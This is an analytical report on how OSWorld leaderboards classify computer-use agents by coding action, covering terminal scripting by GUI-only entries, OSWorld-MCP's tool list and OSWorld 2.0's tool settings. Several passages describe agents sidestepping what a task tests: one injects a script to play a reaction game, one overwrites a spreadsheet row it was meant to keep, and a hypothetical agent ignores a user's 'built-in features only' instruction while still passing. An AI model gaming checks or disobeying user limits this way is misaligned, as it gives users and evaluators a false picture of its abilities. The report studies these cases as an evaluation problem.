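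The verified score is 5.6 points higher than the 47.5% in the technical report. The two scores may come from different benchmark versions or step budgets, so the gap isn't evidence that the model had undisclosed access to a terminal. The technical report seems to mix OSWorld scores from two versions of the benchmark. Its 43.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 matches that model's score on the corrected tasks, while its 42.5% for UI-TARS-1.5 matches the score that Lai and colleagues list for the original ones. It is unclear which version produced the 47.5%. The step budget could also matter because UI-TARS-2 scores higher with more steps.

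### What a model can do and what a run allows

On the English BrowseComp questions, UI-TARS-2 scored more than four times as high when the harness allowed it to use the SDK functions as when it did not. In the notation used for CoAct-1, the model learned to act in A_GUI ∪ A_SDK, but its OSWorld runs apparently allowed only A_GUI. Because the coding mark describes the run, the maintainers would presumably add a row with a "Yes" if they tested the same model again with terminal commands.

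Both models can use code, although the marks might suggest that only AutoGLM-OS can. If anything, UI-TARS-2 is more versatile, since it can issue any shell command directly, while AutoGLM-OS has to choose from a list of functions or type into a terminal window. UI-TARS-2 is also a much larger model, and its entry had twice as many steps, so its higher score doesn't show that code is unhelpful.

Learning to use tools may also improve a model's performance without them. In a separate experiment on finding information, ByteDance trained one model on two interfaces, GUI-only and GUI with SDK functions, and compared it with models trained on just one of them. The total amount of training data was the same, so the mixed model had half as much GUI-only training data as the GUI-only model, but it still did better on GUI-only tasks.

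If that result holds more widely, some of the skill behind a "GUI-only" score could come from training with a terminal. But the result comes from one experiment on one kind of task, and ByteDance built UI-TARS-2 mainly by averaging specialized versions of the model, not by mixed training. It is unknown whether terminal training improved its OSWorld score.

### Coasty CUA v1

Coasty CUA v1 (82.8%), the only agent the leaderboard lists as a general model with a coding action, probably isn't a single model. Coasty is a two-person startup, and its profile on the website of the startup investor Y Combinator (*Coasty*) doesn't name the model or models behind the agent. One founder calls the product a "framework" there, and the launch announcement describes testing different combinations of "models and harnesses".

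Coasty also has an open-source project, *Open Computer Use*, whose description lists terminal access and "multi-agent orchestration". On its GitHub page, Coasty attributes the 82% OSWorld-Verified result to this project, though the maintainers may have tested a different version.

These descriptions fit an agentic framework better than a general model, but they aren't conclusive. People use "framework" loosely, and a single general model from another company would still meet the leaderboard's definition of a general model if it ran in Coasty's harness. If Coasty CUA v1 is a framework, AutoGLM-OS is the only single model on the leaderboard with a coding action.

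## Claude: models entered as GUI-only that can still open a terminal

The leaderboard lists six Claude models by themselves, in 12 rows, all marked "No" for coding action. Claude Fable 5 has the highest score of any GUI-only entry. But Claude can use the keyboard to open a terminal in the virtual machine, so some of the work the leaderboard records as GUI-only may be scripting.

### How much of the benchmark a terminal can do

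Two Epoch AI reviewers estimated how many tasks allow this. One judged whether an agent could finish each task with a terminal alone, or could at least replace much of the intended clicking with a terminal and Python scripts. The other gave a second opinion on a random sample, whose size they don't report. Their percentages are based on how often the two agreed.

By their estimate, an agent could complete about 15% of the 361 tasks that don't involve Google Drive, or roughly 54, using only a terminal. In some of these tasks, the user asks for the command line, for example to force a frozen LibreOffice Writer to quit. In others, the terminal is optional. For example, an agent can install a VS Code extension from a file through the menus or by typing `code --install-extension /home/user/test.vsix`. OSWorld has 24 tasks in its operating-system category, so more than half of these tasks must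 come from other categories.

Another 30% of tasks, or about 108, are meant to be done through the GUI, but scripts could do much of each task. Many of these involve spreadsheets, because Python has packages that edit spreadsheet files directly. Together, the two groups make up almost half of the benchmark.

These are judgments about what is possible, and another reviewer might judge differently. They are at least consistent with the finding that CoAct-1's code-only version solved 35.7% of the tasks without clicking.

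The reviewers also saw agents use scripts without a coding tool. In one task, the user wanted contact information collected from a set of documents into an Excel table. Claude Sonnet 4 installed openpyxl and pandas, two Python packages for handling spreadsheets and other tables. Its harness had no tool for running code, so it presumably typed the installation command into a terminal window. Epoch AI reports that this happened in some other cases too but didn't measure how often, so how much of Sonnet 4's 43.9% came from scripts is unknown.

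The audit's percentages give a rough minimum for how well the best entries did on tasks where scripts are little help. If Claude Fable 5 solved every task in both groups using only scripts, it would score 45%. At least 41 points of its 86.0% must therefore have come from the other 55% of tasks. About 8% of all tasks are impossible, and an agent passes them by giving up. Even if all of those fall within the 55% and Fable 5 recognized every one, it still earned at least 33 of the remaining 47 points, or about 70%. This method gives no minimum for Sonnet 4, because its whole score is below 45%. The estimate is only as good as the reviewers' percentages, but it suggests that Fable 5 is good at using the screen, however often it opens a terminal.

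### Three ways to fill the same cells

One spreadsheet task shows what the coding column can leave out. The user has a spreadsheet open in LibreOffice Calc and wants every blank cell in B1:E30, a range of 120 cells, filled with the value from the cell above.

An agent can do this with the mouse and keyboard. It finds a gap, selects the filled cell above it together with the blank cells, and presses Ctrl+D, which copies the top cell down. It repeats this for each remaining gap and then saves the file. If it selects one row too many, it overwrites a value the user wanted to keep.

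An agent with a coding channel can look at the screen to learn which file is open, then send a script like this one (the file name is made up):

```python
from openpyxl import load_workbook

book = load_workbook("/home/user/example.xlsx")
sheet = book.active
for row in range(2, 31):
    for col in range(2, 6):
        if sheet.cell(row, col).value is None:
            sheet.cell(row, col).value = sheet.cell(row - 1, col).value
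book.save("/home/user/example.xlsx")
```

The script works downward from the second row, filling each empty cell from the one above, so it also fills gaps of several cells correctly. As with CoAct-1, the agent may then need to reopen the file.

The third way is to press Ctrl+Alt+T, type the same script into the terminal window and press Enter. If openpyxl is missing, the agent first types a command to install it.

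| Route | How the agent acts | Coding action | Score if the cells are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clicking and shortcuts | Mouse and keyboard | No | 1 |
| Script through a coding channel | Script sent to the machine | Yes | 1 |
| Script typed into a terminal | Mouse and keyboard | No | 1 |

The scores are equal because the benchmark checks only the final state. The leaderboard would give the first and third routes the same mark and the second a different one, because the column shows which channel an agent had. Yet the second and third routes run identical code and produce the same file. The mark applies to a whole entry, so an agent with a coding channel would presumably keep its "Yes" even if it filled these cells by clicking.

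### Whether a script should count

Using a script is as good as clicking, and often better, if OSWorld is meant to test whether an AI system can get work done on a computer, but it avoids the task's intended difficulty if the aim is to test whether the system can operate programs designed for people.

Epoch AI's reviewers consider terminal tasks appropriate for a benchmark of broad computer use, since a terminal is part of a computer. But they warn that a model's score may rise mainly because it has improved at terminal work, so the score is a weaker measure of its ability to use a GUI. They also point out that a person wouldn't fill B1:E30 with a Python script. That objection seems weak, because the user asked for filled cells and didn't ask the agent to work like a person.

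In the July 2025 revision, XLANG Lab mostly treated unexpected methods as valid solutions that its grading had missed. One task, for example, asked the agent to join two data files without saying what to do with their header rows, and the team decided to give full marks for every valid way of joining them. It had also wrongly marked some tasks as impossible because it hadn't thought of using a second application. None of its examples involves a script that replaces ordinary clicking, but the same reasoning would seem to allow one.

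The team also narrowed some instructions with phrases such as "using only built-in features" or "without launching separate web browser". The purpose seems to be to make clear when a task is impossible, rather than to ban scripts. According to XLANG Lab, downloading an image is possible but downloading one in GIMP is not, and some instructions had failed to say which was meant. Without the restriction, an agent that got the image another way would be unfairly marked wrong if the checking script counted only giving up as correct.

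Such a restriction is also hard to enforce on an ordinary task. An agent told to export a picture using only GIMP's built-in features could convert the file from the command line instead. It would be disobeying the user, but a script that checks only the exported file would still accept the result if the file was correct.

More serious evidence against relying on scripted solutions comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Agent Arena*. The team includes Tianbao Xie, one of OSWorld's maintainers. In their study, people submitted their own tasks, and two unnamed agents carried out each task on identical virtual machines. The person then watched the recordings, judged whether each agent had succeeded and chose the better one. The study has 2,201 votes from 1,058 people on 12 agents. The table compares four of the agents with their best verified scores on OSWorld:

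| Agent | Judged correct in the Arena | Votes | OSWorld-Verified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.3% | 507 | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.0% | 416 | 43.9% |
| CoAct-1 | 41.8% | 110 | 60.8% |
| OpenAI's Operator | 37.4% | 511 | 31.3% (computer-use-preview) |

CoAct-1 had by far the best OSWorld score of the four but did worse than both Claude models on tasks from real users. Wang and colleagues say this is because it often ran code when clicking would have worked better, and because its scripts could fail in ways the screen recording didn't show. It was competitive on technical work such as debugging. Its successful attempts averaged only about three steps, which the researchers take as a sign that its tools solve narrow problems efficiently but don't generalize well to open-ended ones.

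They conclude that benchmarks can reward agents for using tools in ways that don't help real users. This is plausible, but CoAct-1's result rests on only 110 votes, and its ten-point deficit to Sonnet 4 is barely large enough to rule out chance. The two agents also use different underlying models. Operator is a better comparison than Claude because OpenAI built it on the same line of computer-use models that CoAct-1 uses for clicking. CoAct-1 scored about four points higher than Operator in the Arena, so its planner and Programmer don't seem to have made it worse than a similar screen-only agent, but its lead over Operator on OSWorld was almost 30 points.

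The complaint about hidden failures also applies more to a coding channel than to a script in a terminal window, because the script appears in the recording. Seeing the script may be little help to a user who doesn't know Python.

It seems right to give an agent credit for a script that does what the user asked. But if scripts count, a high score from a GUI-only entry is evidence only that the agent can finish the tasks with a mouse and keyboard, and it may not be able to use all the programs involved.

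### The tools Claude receives

Claude can have a coding channel if a developer provides one. An example request to Claude Opus 5.5 in *computer use tool*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, lists separate tools for controlling the screen, editing text files and running Bash commands. According to the page, Claude typically uses the text-editing and Bash tools alongside the screen tool. As with UI-TARS-2, Claude's "No" on the leaderboard therefore describes the run rather than the model.

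The exact tools Claude had in the verified runs are harder to establish because XLANG Lab's announcement doesn't list them. The lab says it based its code for the Claude agents largely on Computer Agent Arena and partly on the model providers' own examples. If it copied an example with a Bash tool unchanged, Claude would have had a coding action.

Indirect evidence suggests that it didn't. Wang and colleagues report that agents in the Arena use a shared set of mouse and keyboard actions, plus signals for finishing, giving up or asking the user a question. Epoch AI also describes Sonnet 4 as having no code execution tool. Both accounts fit the "No" in the workbook. They are less informative about Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, whose entries date from August 2026 and may use newer code. For those two, the "No" itself is the main evidence.

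Anthropic also runs OSWorld-Verified itself and publishes the results in its system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and risks. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes the agent as acting through the mouse and keyboard, with a 1080p screen and at most 100 steps. The later cards use the same description.

Anthropic doesn't fully list the tools used for OSWorld in any of the cards, but it does state when Claude had Python on other tests. For example, ScreenSpot-Pro tests whether a model can find small buttons and other elements in screenshots of professional software. In the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview scored 79.3% on it without tools and 93.0% with Python and an image-cropping tool. Code can evidently help a model use a graphical interface as well as bypass it. Anthropic doesn't label the OSWorld results as using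 Python, so Claude presumably had no Python tool in those runs.

The cards mention one extra tool for OSWorld, a zoom tool, which presumably gives the model a closer view of part of the screen. It can't change anything on the computer, and the leaderboard has no column for it.

### Mythos Preview before and after a harness fix

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had scored 79.6%, averaged over five runs. The following month, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic said it had fixed a bug in its harness that affected the zoom tool when the model sent several actions together. It had also raised the harness's limit on output per turn from 16,000 tokens to 128,000. When it retested earlier models, it found that it had been underreporting their scores.

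Anthropic reported in the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Mythos Preview scored 85.4% with the new harness, a gain of 5.8 points, or about 21 tasks. Anthropic doesn't say how much each change contributed. The higher token limit could matter because Anthropic ran these tests at the maximum reasoning effort, and a model that reasons at length may run out of tokens before it chooses an action.

The harness fix made a slightly larger difference than the coding agent did in Agent S3, where this new way to run code added 4.7 points. A leaderboard row for either version of the Mythos Preview test would presumably have the same labels, with "General model" as the approach type, "No" for coding action and a budget of 100 steps.

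The fix also changes the comparison between generations of Claude. On the same harness, Mythos 5 scored 85.0%, 0.4 points below Mythos Preview, which is effectively a tie. Compared with Mythos Preview's original score of 79.6%, the newer model seemed more than five points better.

### Developer-reported scores

The results in Anthropic's system cards are developer-reported rather than verified. Steel.dev's *OSWorld* leaderboard (2026), an independent list of published results, includes 23 scores as of 11 October 2026, most of them from developers. Steel.dev warns that such results may differ in step budget, operating system version and permitted tools.

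For a few models, both kinds of score are available:

| Model | Developer-reported | Verified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.4% | 62.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 72.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.0% | 86.0% |

Three of the four pairs agree to within 1.5 points, and in two of those the developer's own figure is lower. This is reassuring, at least for these companies. The exception is Sonnet 4.6, whose verified result dates from March 2026, before Anthropic announced the harness changes. The higher score comes from the revised harness, so the changes probably explain much of the gap.

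This affects the earlier comparison with Pointer Agent, the framework with a coding action that scored 81.5% using Sonnet 4.6. It leads the model alone by 9.4 points on the verified score but by only 3.0 points on Anthropic's later one. At least part of the 9.4-point lead may be due to a faulty harness in the model's own entry rather than to the framework and its coding action.

Developer-reported scores also fill gaps in the official leaderboard. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro have no verified entries, but Anthropic's results table for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists GPT-5.5 at 78.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 76.2%. Anthropic took these figures from the developers' publications or from benchmark leaderboards. It doesn't state in the table whether either model had a coding action.

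### GUI-only and hybrid scores over time

In July 2025, the best single model without a coding action was Claude Sonnet 4, with 43.9%. The best hybrid system, CoAct-1, reached 60.8% a week later. By August 2026, the top scores in the two groups were 86.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 90.2% for Intelligence-Indeed Agent. The gap between the groups seems to have narrowed from 17 points to four.

However, Sonnet 4 was not the best GUI-only entry of summer 2025. The framework Agent S2.5 with o3 also had no coding action, and it scored 56.0%. The dates in Yutori's copy of the workbook make it possible to follow all three groups. The last column leaves out the Agent S3 entries that chose among ten attempts:

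| Up to the end of | Best GUI-only model | Best GUI-only entry of any type | Best hybrid, one attempt per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | 43.9% | 56.0% | 60.8% |
| October 2025 | 62.9% | 62.9% | 63.4% |
| December 2025 | 62.9% | 67.1% | 66.0% |
| April 2026 | 80.4% | 80.4% | 78.3% |
| 7 August 2026 | 86.0% | 86.0% | 90.2% |

When GUI-only frameworks are included, the hybrids' lead was almost the same in August 2025 (4.8 points) as a year later (4.2 points), though GUI-only entries were sometimes ahead in between. Judging by the dates, the GUI-only model Holo3-35B-A3B had the highest score on the whole leaderboard from 20 April 2026 until Pointer Agent reached 83.6% on 21 May. Holo3-35B-A3B led the best hybrid by only 2.1 points, about the same as the standard deviation of its two runs.

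The larger change is that single models overtook frameworks in GUI-only work. In August 2025 the best framework was 12 points ahead of the best model. A year later the best model was 19 points ahead, although nobody had entered a new GUI-only framework since December 2025.

The current hybrid lead of 4.2 points is about 15 tasks and comes from one run of each system. The coding action could explain it, but Intelligence-Indeed Agent also uses a different workflow from Fable 5. The GUI-only scores also don't measure what an agent can do without scripts, because none of these agents was required to avoid the terminal.

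By 11 October, the highest score on Steel.dev's list was 86.1%, which Alibaba reported for Qwen3.8-Max. The list omits Intelligence-Indeed Agent's higher verified score, so this was not an overall record. Xiaomi reported 82.0% for MiMo-V2.6-Pro without giving the step budget, number of runs or harness settings. The list has no column for coding actions, and only its note on Kimi K2.5 specifies that the agent was limited to GUI actions. Qwen3.8-Max matches Fable 5's score, but it can't be placed in either group without a record of its tools. Another Qwen system, Qwen-UI-Agent, sends many of its commands directly to the operating system, so Qwen3.8-Max may not have reached 86.1% through GUI actions alone.

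## OSWorld-MCP and OSWorld 2.0: recording the tools an agent is given

On the 2025 leaderboard, a "Yes" for coding action can apparently mean anything from a function that fills spreadsheet cells to a shell with administrator rights. Two later benchmarks build on OSWorld. OSWorld-MCP, from October 2025, gives every agent the same list of tools. OSWorld 2.0, from June 2026, has a "tool setting" column, but it mostly shows how many actions an agent may take in one step.

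### A shared list of 158 tools

Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) argue in *OSWorld-MCP* that it is unfair to compare agents that call tools, such as CoAct-1 and AutoGLM-OS, with agents tested only on using the graphical interface. They offer every agent the same tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI applications to outside programs and data. At each step, the agent can either use the mouse and keyboard or call a tool.

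To make its tools, OSWorld-MCP had OpenAI's o3 write code to solve each OSWorld task, using prompts modeled on CoAct-1's. It kept the 72 solutions that worked, had o3 turn them into tools, and added 192 tools from existing MCP servers. At least two reviewers examined each of the 264 candidates, rejecting duplicates and tools that could solve only one task. Of the 158 that passed, 133 help with tasks and 25 serve as distractors. None of the 158 is specific to GIMP or Thunderbird.

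Some of the tools seem tailored to the benchmark, although Jia and colleagues conclude that they are not. One tool fills blank cells with the value from the cell above, which is exactly what the user wants in the B1:E30 task. Another changes the VS Code debug-console setting that CoAct-1's Programmer failed to find. A person might well want either function, but o3 wrote its code by working through the benchmark's own tasks, so the tools probably help more on OSWorld than on other work.

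The published list is still far more informative than a "Yes", because anyone can check what each tool does. For example, no tool runs an arbitrary script, but one writes files and another opens a terminal window, so an agent could save a script, open a terminal and type the command to run it.

### Measuring the decision to use a tool

Reviewers also went through the 361 tasks that don't involve Google Drive. They judged that at least one tool would make the work substantially more efficient in 250 of them, and that none would in the other 111. Jia and colleagues use this division to define a "tool invocation rate":

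TIR = (n_t + n_g) / (N_t + N_g).

N_t is the number of tasks where a tool helps (250), and n_t is how many of these the agent solved after calling a tool. N_g is the number of other tasks (111), and n_g is how many of these it solved without calling one.

The rate's name is misleading, because an agent can raise its rate by not using a tool. The rate also counts only solved tasks, so it can't exceed the agent's accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest rate of any single model, 36.3%, which Jia and colleagues take as evidence that models still struggle to use tools. But Sonnet 4 solved only 43.3% of the tasks in that test, so it made the "right" choice in about 84% of the tasks it solved. The same problem affects their finding that agents with higher rates are more accurate, since a task must be solved to count toward the rate.

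The rate also doesn't account for scripts typed into a terminal. If an agent solved the B1:E30 task that way, without calling an MCP tool, the formula would count that as the wrong choice.

### The same agents with and without tools

The accuracy results are more useful. Jia and colleagues tested seven agents with and without the tools, three times each. These are the averages with a budget of 50 steps. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows how often an agent had called a tool in the tasks that it solved and where a tool helps:

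| Agent | GUI only | GUI and tools | Tool invocation rate | Solved tasks with a tool call |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 13.9% | 14.8% | 10.9% | 62% |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.8% | 25.2% | 21.0% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 27.2% | 21.5% | 79% |
| Seed1.5-VL | 34.0% | 38.4% | 29.0% | 63% |
| Qwen3-VL | 33.8% | 39.1% | 29.5% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.1% | 43.3% | 36.3% | 83% |
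| Agent S2.5 with o3 | 47.1% | 49.5% | 35.3% | 67% |

Every agent improved with tools, but o3 and Gemini gained 12 to 14 points while the others gained about five at most. Those two were bad at clicking and good at calling functions. Qwen2.5-VL was just as bad at clicking but gained only 0.9 points, so a weak agent doesn't automatically gain much from tools.

Two of the rows come close to the comparison missing from the 2025 leaderboard, where nobody had entered o3 alone with a coding action. Tools added 12.4 points to o3's score when it ran alone, but only 2.4 points when it ran in the Agent S2.5 framework. The framework itself added 34 points to o3's score without tools and 24 with them. These tools seem to add little once a grounder and workflow have made an agent good at using the screen. The comparison is imperfect because o3 alone ran in a harness designed for another model, GUI-Owl,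 and because fixed functions may help less than the ability to write any script.

With the tools, the average number of steps also fell, from 44.8 to 32.1 for o3 and from 24.7 to 20.1 for Sonnet 4. Unlike CoAct-1's averages, these appear to include failed attempts, since o3 is very unlikely to have averaged almost 45 steps on the few tasks it solved by clicking.

Even with a fixed list, the way the harness presents the tools can affect an agent's score. The harness normally shows an agent only the tools relevant to the current application. When Gemini 2.5 Pro received all 158 tool descriptions, its score with 15 steps fell from 20.5% to 15.5%. Listing the tools in random instead of alphabetical order raised it to 22.7%. That increase is puzzling because it came entirely from tasks where no tool was supposed to help, and it may be due to chance.

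The published scores have also changed. The project's code repository, X-PLUG's *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), lists o3 at 17.6% with tools and 15 steps, compared with 20.4% in the paper. This reduces o3's gain over its GUI-only score of 8.3% from 12.1 points to 9.3. Sonnet 4's 50-step score is higher in the repository, at 45.0%. The repository doesn't explain the differences, and its leaderboard omits the GUI-only runs, so readers need the paper to see how much the tools raised each score.

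A fixed tool list makes comparisons fairer partly by excluding some systems. An entry with CoAct-1's Programmer or Agent S3's coding agent would not have the same tools as the other entries. OSWorld-MCP can compare how well agents use one set of tools, but it can't classify agents that come with their own. The coding-action column is meant to classify those agents.

### OSWorld 2.0's long tasks and partial scores

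XLANG Lab and its collaborators built *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) because the best agents were close to solving the original tasks. It has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as the original tasks. Many use self-hosted copies of websites such as Gmail and Slack, so that the pages don't change between tests.

In one task, a researcher wants to claim expenses for a conference and a talk. The agent must read the reimbursement policy, find receipts in an inbox, check them against bank records, and fill in a new claim using the researcher's employee number from an old one. Some tasks change while the agent works, for example when a manager sends a message with a new budget limit. In others, the agent must notice that something is missing and ask a simulated user about it.

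The script still checks the final state, but it now has an average of 27 checkpoints per task. Most are ordinary checks of files and settings, while a language model judges those that account for about 12% of the total score. *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that learn by exploring new environments, gives the two summary scores as formulas:

Partial = 100 × Σ s_i / N

Binary = 100 × (number of tasks with s_i = 1) / N

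Here s_i is the score on task i, from 0 to 1, and N is the number of tasks. One attempt at the expenses task took 493 steps and scored 0.76. Its output had slightly wrong details and was missing some images. An agent that scored 0.76 on every task would have a partial score of 76% and a binary score of zero.

In June 2026, the best agent on *OSWorld 2.0* was Claude Opus 4.8, with a binary score of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%. The same model scores 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. Snorkel AI, which helped develop *OSWorld 2.0*, keeps a leaderboard for it. By early December, the top entry there was Claude Opus 5, with a binary score of 44.3% and a partial score of 77.7%.

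### What "Standard" and "Batch tool" permit

The leaderboard has columns for the reasoning level, the step budget and the tool setting. The reasoning level is how much the developer lets a model think, from "low" to "max". With 500 steps, raising Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning level from medium to max increased its partial score from 33.9% to 41.5% but lowered its binary score from 9.3% to 8.3%, a difference of one task.

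Under "Standard", the model makes one tool call per step. Under "Batch tool", it can make several before seeing the next screenshot, such as clicking a field, typing a value and pressing Enter. The model can take the same actions in both settings. In both, Claude uses Anthropic's computer-use tool and the other models send pyautogui commands.

Yuan and colleagues don't list a separate shell tool for either setting. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), a paper on a hybrid system tested on the benchmark, also describes the main official entries as typically relying only on GUI actions. So neither setting probably includes a shell, though "typically" allows for exceptions.

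Two models ran under both settings, with 500 steps and maximum reasoning:

| Model and setting | Binary | Partial | Steps per task | Tool calls per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.8, Standard | 18.5% | 49.3% | 190.5 | 190.5 |
| Opus 4.8, Batch tool | 20.6% | 54.8% | 103 | 481.8 |
| Opus 4.7, Standard | 13.9% | 49.1% | 318.4 | 318.4 |
| Opus 4.7, Batch tool | 18.2% | 48.9% | 160.7 | 597.1 |

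Binary scores were higher with batching by about two tasks for Opus 4.8 and five for Opus 4.7, but these differences could be due to chance if each configuration was run only once. Batching had a much clearer effect on how many tool calls each step contained. With batching, Opus 4.8 made 2.5 times as many tool calls in just over half as many steps.

The tool setting therefore helps readers interpret step budgets, which was difficult on the 2025 leaderboard. With 150 steps, GPT-5.5 has a partial score of 46.7% and Opus 4.7 has 20.3%. With 500 steps, they nearly tie at 49.5% and 49.1%. But GPT-5.5 always batches its calls, while these Opus 4.7 results are from the Standard setting, so the gap at 150 steps partly reflects how much each model could do in a step.

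### Terminal use under both settings

Terminal commands made up 24.7% of the agents' actions, nearly the same share as clicks (27.4%), although Yuan and colleagues say their benchmark makes operating the GUI "the central object of evaluation". In the expenses task, the agent typed and ran a Python script to assemble three Word documents for the claim.

The team also classified how four models had approached each task. GPT-5.5 wrote the labels from reports on each attempt, and people checked them:

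| Model | Made some use of code | Mainly code | Mainly GUI | Deliberate mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.4% | 71.3% | 4.6% | 20.4% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 87.0% | 16.7% | 13.9% | 62.0% |
| MiniMax M3 | 88.9% | 13.0% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Opus 4.7 | 75.9% | 13.9% | 26.9% | 47.2% |

The remaining attempts were mostly searching and retrying. "Code" covers inspecting files or hidden data in a web page as well as shell commands and scripts, so the first column overstates how often an agent did the work with a script. The paper's text also gives GPT-5.5's reliance on code as 78%, without explaining the difference from 71.3%.

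Even so, the labels are much better evidence of how agents worked than any of the leaderboard's columns. All of Sonnet 4.6's official results are from the Standard setting, and it used some code in 87% of tasks, so "Standard" clearly doesn't mean "GUI only".

Code sometimes let an agent avoid the skill that a task was meant to test. In a browser game that requires quick reactions, GPT-5.5 added a script to the page to read the pixels and press the keys. It got a passing score, but Yuan and colleagues recorded its reaction to moving images as "untested". In another task, GPT-5.5 edited a spreadsheet's underlying XML to add approved purchases and overwrote a row it was supposed to preserve. Opus 4.7 relied more on the program's visible interface and kept that row intact, though it missed a later approval.

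### What the new columns leave out

OSWorld 2.0's three columns omit two things that the 2025 leaderboard recorded: whether a system uses coding actions, and whether it is a model or a framework. LongHorizon-Harness, for example, has GUI actions and a separate role that runs shell commands on the same virtual machine. It would presumably get a "Yes" for coding action on the 2025 leaderboard, but the OSWorld 2.0 columns can't show this, since the system could run shell commands with or without batching. Snorkel AI also labels the tool-setting column "Approach", which is easy to confuse with the 2025 approach types.

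Many entries have no tool setting. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) combines the official results with developers' own. As of 3 September, the tool setting was blank for nine of its 22 entries with 500 steps, including the top five. Epoch AI charts the binary scores and keeps the reasoning and tool settings in a separate data export.

These tables also omit the benchmark's version, although Yuan and colleagues say results are comparable only within one release. They fix the versions of the tasks, websites and software in each release, a clear improvement on the rolling edits to OSWorld-Verified. But developers have since used different releases and subsets. *RSIAgent*, for example, reports on 82 "offline" tasks from the August release. Yutori lists OpenAI's 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's 77.9% for Claude Fable 5.1 one after the other, but Steel.dev notes that OpenAI's score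 also comes from the offline subset, while Anthropic's comes from a run with modified tasks and grading.

Snorkel AI's table lists Opus 5 twice at maximum reasoning, both times with the batch tool and 500 steps, with binary scores of 44.3% and 31.4%. Steel.dev identifies the lower score as Snorkel AI's own run. None of the table's columns explains the 13-point gap, which is several times larger than the effect of batching on either older Opus model.

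### The cost of finer classes

Each column or class added to remedy this leaves fewer entries to compare. Snorkel AI lists seven entries at 300 steps, and only GPT-5.5 used the batch tool, so there is no other batched entry to compare it with. Filling such gaps is expensive. Testing Opus 4.8 with the batch tool cost about $72 per task, or roughly $7,800 for all 108 tasks.

A class for agents that never use code would also be hard to police. Removing the terminal would not be enough, because an agent can run a script in a browser, as GPT-5.5 did in the game, or in a program's own Python console. One agent, asked to make a 3D model of a bracket, wrote its script inside the design program FreeCAD. A maintainer would need the record of the whole attempt to find the script, and would then have to decide whether it counts as using the program or bypassing it.
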